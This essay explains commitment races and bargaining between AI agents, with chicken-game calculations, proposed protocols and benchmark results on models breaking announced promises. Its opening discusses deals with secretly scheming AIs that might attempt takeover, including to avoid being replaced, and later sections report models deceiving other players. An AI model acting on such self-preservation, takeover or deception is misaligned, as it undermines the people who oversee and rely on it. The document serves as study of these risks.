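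Trade would also have to remain valuable as AIs became more capable. An AI could trade peacefully while its chance of success grew from 5% to 40%, so future trade must still be worth more to it than the 40% chance. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable to AIs long after AIs surpass human abilities. They accept that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people, and that legal rights would not remove every cause of conflict.

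Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering deals to early AIs that secretly pursue their own goals, partly to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous AIs later. An AI that expects to be replaced soon might accept a smaller offer. If success is worth 100, an AI with a 10% chance of surviving the year can expect only 5 from its best option, so any offer worth more than 5 should be enough. With a 90% chance of surviving, it can expect 36 by waiting, so it would need a larger offer. In either case, the AI would have to believe that people would keep their side of the deal.

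## Why might agents race to commit first?

An AI that expects its developers to replace it may act before it is ready. Agents may also rush when they bargain with each other. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that each of two bargaining agents may want to commit before learning what the other has done, and may therefore make a bad commitment.

Agents may race to commit first if they look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten a rival if they expect it to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more threats. If Ann learns that Ben has irrevocably claimed most of a prize, she does best to accept the rest, even if he made the claim purely to exploit her. Each of them would therefore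 like to make a claim before learning about the other's.

Both agents would also make better commitments if they both took more time to think and learn, but each gains individually by committing sooner.

Even commitments meant to deter bullies can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullying, but use different rules for what counts as a fair demand. Suppose two such AIs, Ann and Ben, are dividing 100 hours of computer time, and Ben can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Ann gets about 67 and Ben 33. If Ann follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben follows Nash, they demand about 117 hours between them, and each is committed to punishing the other for bullying.

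Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might be more prone to them. An AI could edit its own code so that it cannot back down, and could prove this to others more easily than a person can. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. An AI may also care less about seeming weak if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is large, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

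### What "first" means

Which agent leads and which follows depends on what each knows when it decides, so an agent can follow a commitment that its rival has not yet made. Suppose Ann will commit on Friday, and Ben learns this on Monday by reading her code. If he gives way on Tuesday, he is the follower, even though he acted three days before her.

Agents may also commit before they learn of each other's commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either has finished checking.

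Thinking about rivals is risky for an agent that is good at predicting others, because it may discover a rival's commitment just by thinking. If learning of the commitment would make it give in, it has a reason to commit before it thinks much about anyone else, when it knows least. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to be especially strong in acausal bargaining, in which agents never communicate and influence each other only through their predictions of each other.

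### How often would two agents crash?

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben: swerve | Ben: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Ann: straight | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window and Ben sees it, he swerves and she earns 5. Now suppose each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to throw out the wheel or to wait and respond. If both wait, assume they agree to swerve. Let p be the probability that Ben commits. Ann is willing to randomise only if committing and waiting are worth the same:

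5(1 − p) − 10p = 3(1 − p) + p, which gives p = 2/13.

Each player therefore commits about 15% of the time, and they crash about 2.4% of the time. In two other equilibria, one player always commits and the other always waits, but the rules don't determine who does which.

Waiting and responding is no safer than choosing simultaneously. Committing and waiting have the same payoffs here as going straight and swerving in the original game, so the crash rate is the same. If players who both waited could not agree to swerve and had to play the simultaneous game, the total crash rate would rise to about 4.6%.

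The table shows what happens when one payoff changes:

| Change | Each commits | Both crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 2.4% | 2.69 |
| A crash is worth −100 | 2% | 0.04% | 2.96 |
| Going straight alone is worth 9 | 35% | 12.5% | 2.29 |
| Swerving alone is worth −5 | 29% | 8.2% | 0.71 |

Crashes become more common when the gain from winning or the loss from giving way is larger. Making a crash more harmful leaves both players better off on average, because they risk it so much less often.

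These rates hold only if each player correctly estimates how often the other commits. If each believed the other committed 10% of the time instead of 15%, committing would look better than waiting, so both would commit and crash every time. Players who met repeatedly could correct this mistake, but agents in a commitment race bind themselves before they can learn from it.

### Would capable agents be so hasty?

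*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that a highly capable AI has no need to rush. It only has to commit before it looks at the other agent's commitment, and before its reasoning becomes too long for the other agent to reproduce. Until then, it can keep thinking about what others will accept.

It can also limit the damage from a misjudgement by punishing demands in proportion to how excessive they are. Suppose Ann and Ben each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49%, plus half a point for every point their own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so a two-point overlap in their demands destroys six points of pie. Under the same rule, demands of 60% would leave each with only 20%, and demands of two-thirds would leave nothing. The rule therefore limits the damage only if the agents already roughly agree on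 what is fair.

The essay's author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. Ann could add an exception to her commitment and give in to any rival that committed before it could have known about the exception. This would avoid some fights without encouraging anyone to commit, because those rivals couldn't have been counting on the exception. But if agents reason this way, a rival that commits early, without thinking, wins after all, and the race to commit first may return.

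Another way to remove the reward for racing is to sometimes refuse unfair demands. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10, Ann considers 5 each fair, and Ben has committed to demanding 6. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, he expects slightly less than 5, so he would have done better to ask for 5. This is true whether or not he committed first.

This works only if Ben adjusts his demand to her policy. If he sincerely believes that 6 is fair, they lose about one deal in six. He could also commit to punishing anyone who rejects his standard of fairness, and then they would race to commit to standards instead of demands.

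*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives two more reasons why capable agents might fight. First, they could split what they are competing for according to each side's chance of winning a fight, but each may suspect the other of exaggerating its chances. Second, they may agree that fighting is wasteful but disagree about what to do instead. If a fight would be wasteful enough, each can argue that even giving it everything would leave both better off than fighting.

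### Agents that information cannot hurt

Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent should have no reason to avoid information. They have in mind an updateless agent, which uses its initial beliefs to choose the best policy for every situation it might face, then follows that policy whatever it learns. If that policy is to refuse threats, the agent can safely learn about a threat because it will refuse anyway.

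An agent needs accurate beliefs about its rivals to choose a good policy. Suppose Ann must choose a policy for the game of chicken before she meets anyone. Most rivals will find out her policy and respond in their own interest, while a stubborn minority will go straight regardless. If she always gives way, everyone goes straight and she earns 1. If she never gives way, she earns 5 against the responsive rivals and −10 against the stubborn ones. Never giving way is better if fewer than about 27% of rivals are stubborn.

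If Ann believes the figure is 20%, she never gives way. When she then learns that Ben is stubborn, she crashes, as her policy requires. Ben may be stubborn only because he made the same calculation about her.

An updateless agent can choose a policy that uses some later information, but it must decide in advance which information to use, and a rival might exploit that choice. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it as early as possible.

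### Commitments that stay revocable for a while

A proposed protocol called the boomerang is meant to make early commitments safer by keeping them revocable for a fixed period. Agents post their commitments on a shared system that records their order. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke its commitment. Only the agent that posted later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's.

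Suppose Ann posts a commitment to go straight, and Ben posts the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Ben's sealed decision is to revoke his commitment if Ann keeps hers. Ann keeps hers, so when the system opens the decisions, she goes straight and he swerves. The protocol still rewards whoever posts first, but the agents no longer crash just because neither saw the other's commitment in time.

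Ben might still keep his commitment because he hopes Ann will back down, or because he wants a reputation for never giving way. Agents could also commit outside the system, so the protocol works only if commitments made elsewhere are harder to make or less credible. An agent could also announce its decision early and pay a trusted third party to submit it, which would make the decision credible before the period ended.

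The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a more basic objection to revocable demands. If Ben knows that Ann will withdraw her demand when it conflicts with his, he can safely demand more. Ann may foresee this and choose a demand she cannot withdraw.

### Making conflict less costly

The Center's research agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two AIs could make the same demands as before, but agree that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't need to agree beforehand on what is fair.

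An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal, a new and otherwise unimportant goal that it protects as firmly as its real ones. A rival could then threaten the surrogate goal instead of the real ones, and carrying out the threat would do less damage.

These methods work only if the agents don't respond by demanding more. Suppose Ann and Ben replace the crash in chicken with a minor collision worth −1 to each. If each still committed 15% of the time, their average payoff would rise from 2.69 to 2.91. But because a collision would now do less harm, each would commit half the time. They would then collide 25% of the time and average only 2, less than the original 2.69.

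The Center recognises this problem and expects agents to join such arrangements only if joining doesn't raise the other side's demands. One possible condition is that each agent demands the same as it would have if the other had refused to join. Agents would need some way to verify this, and they may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

Early decisions could rule out these arrangements. For example, developers might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center hopes to persuade AI companies to keep the option open, but reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

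### Can today's agents commit at all?

Recent models often avoid the worst outcome in chicken. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 379 high-stakes stories with the structure of chicken. On average, the models made the choices that maximised the total payoff 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 92% of the time, GPT-5.2 91%, Grok 4.1 Fast 54% and Qwen3 8B 36%. In many of the stories, the total was just as high when only one side gave way as when both did, so these percentages don't measure how often models gave way. The models chose simultaneously and had no way to commit.

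Agents can race to commit only if they can bind themselves. Fu and colleagues' bank depositors could do so because the software enforced their promises. Without enforcement, an announcement is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't bind anyone or directly affect the speaker's payoff.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested how nine models treat such announcements. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. Across six one-shot games, the models broke 56.6% of these promises, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke 72.9% when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% when their gain would come at the group's expense.

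But the models had not made these promises themselves, and they were instructed to maximise their own outcome. The researchers also assigned every possible announcement, including foolish ones. An agent that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two actions, and five-sixths of the time in the three with six actions. That averages 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. Many models therefore seem to have given the assigned words little weight, which is different from planning to deceive. Most models also usually broke their promises without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

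In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi and colleagues let agents write their own announcements. Groups of five copies of the same model played each game for ten rounds. The table shows how often they did something other than what they had announced:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
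| Go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Catch fish from a lake that overfishing destroys | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer, or leave it to someone else | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Contribute to a shared fund | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Choose an effort level, with rewards set by the lowest | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Claude's agents kept every promise in the last game, but not necessarily because they had promised. They all chose the highest effort, and once the others had done so, keeping the promise was also the most profitable choice.

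Agents that kept their announcements did not always cooperate, either. In the restaurant game, everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive meal. Claude's agents kept ordering the expensive meal in both rounds. They broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because they had started announcing that they would order it.

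Mixed groups fared worse when one model relied on announcements that another ignored. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 when it announced first, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 to their 2.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' promises to order a cheap meal as binding and ordered one too, while the other models did not treat announcements as binding. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

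That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Llama agents rarely did what they had said they would do in this game, yet when two of them played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the reported payoffs favoured Llama by 2.85.

The bar game is the closest of the six games to chicken, because each player wants to go if enough others stay away. Groups of Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed at home, so they earned almost nothing. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, while the Llama agents again earned almost nothing. The payoff gaps in this game were among the largest in Shi and colleagues' results, although they describe the gaps as minimal. Llama's announcements did not keep Claude away, as a real commitment to go might have done.

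Agents could make real commitments if developers gave them tools such as software-enforced contracts or subagents with fixed instructions that others can inspect. To test for a commitment race, researchers could offer agents such a tool in a game of chicken and let them use it either before or after checking what their rival had done. If Kokotajlo is right, agents that expect their rival to give way should often commit without checking, even when checking carries no penalty.
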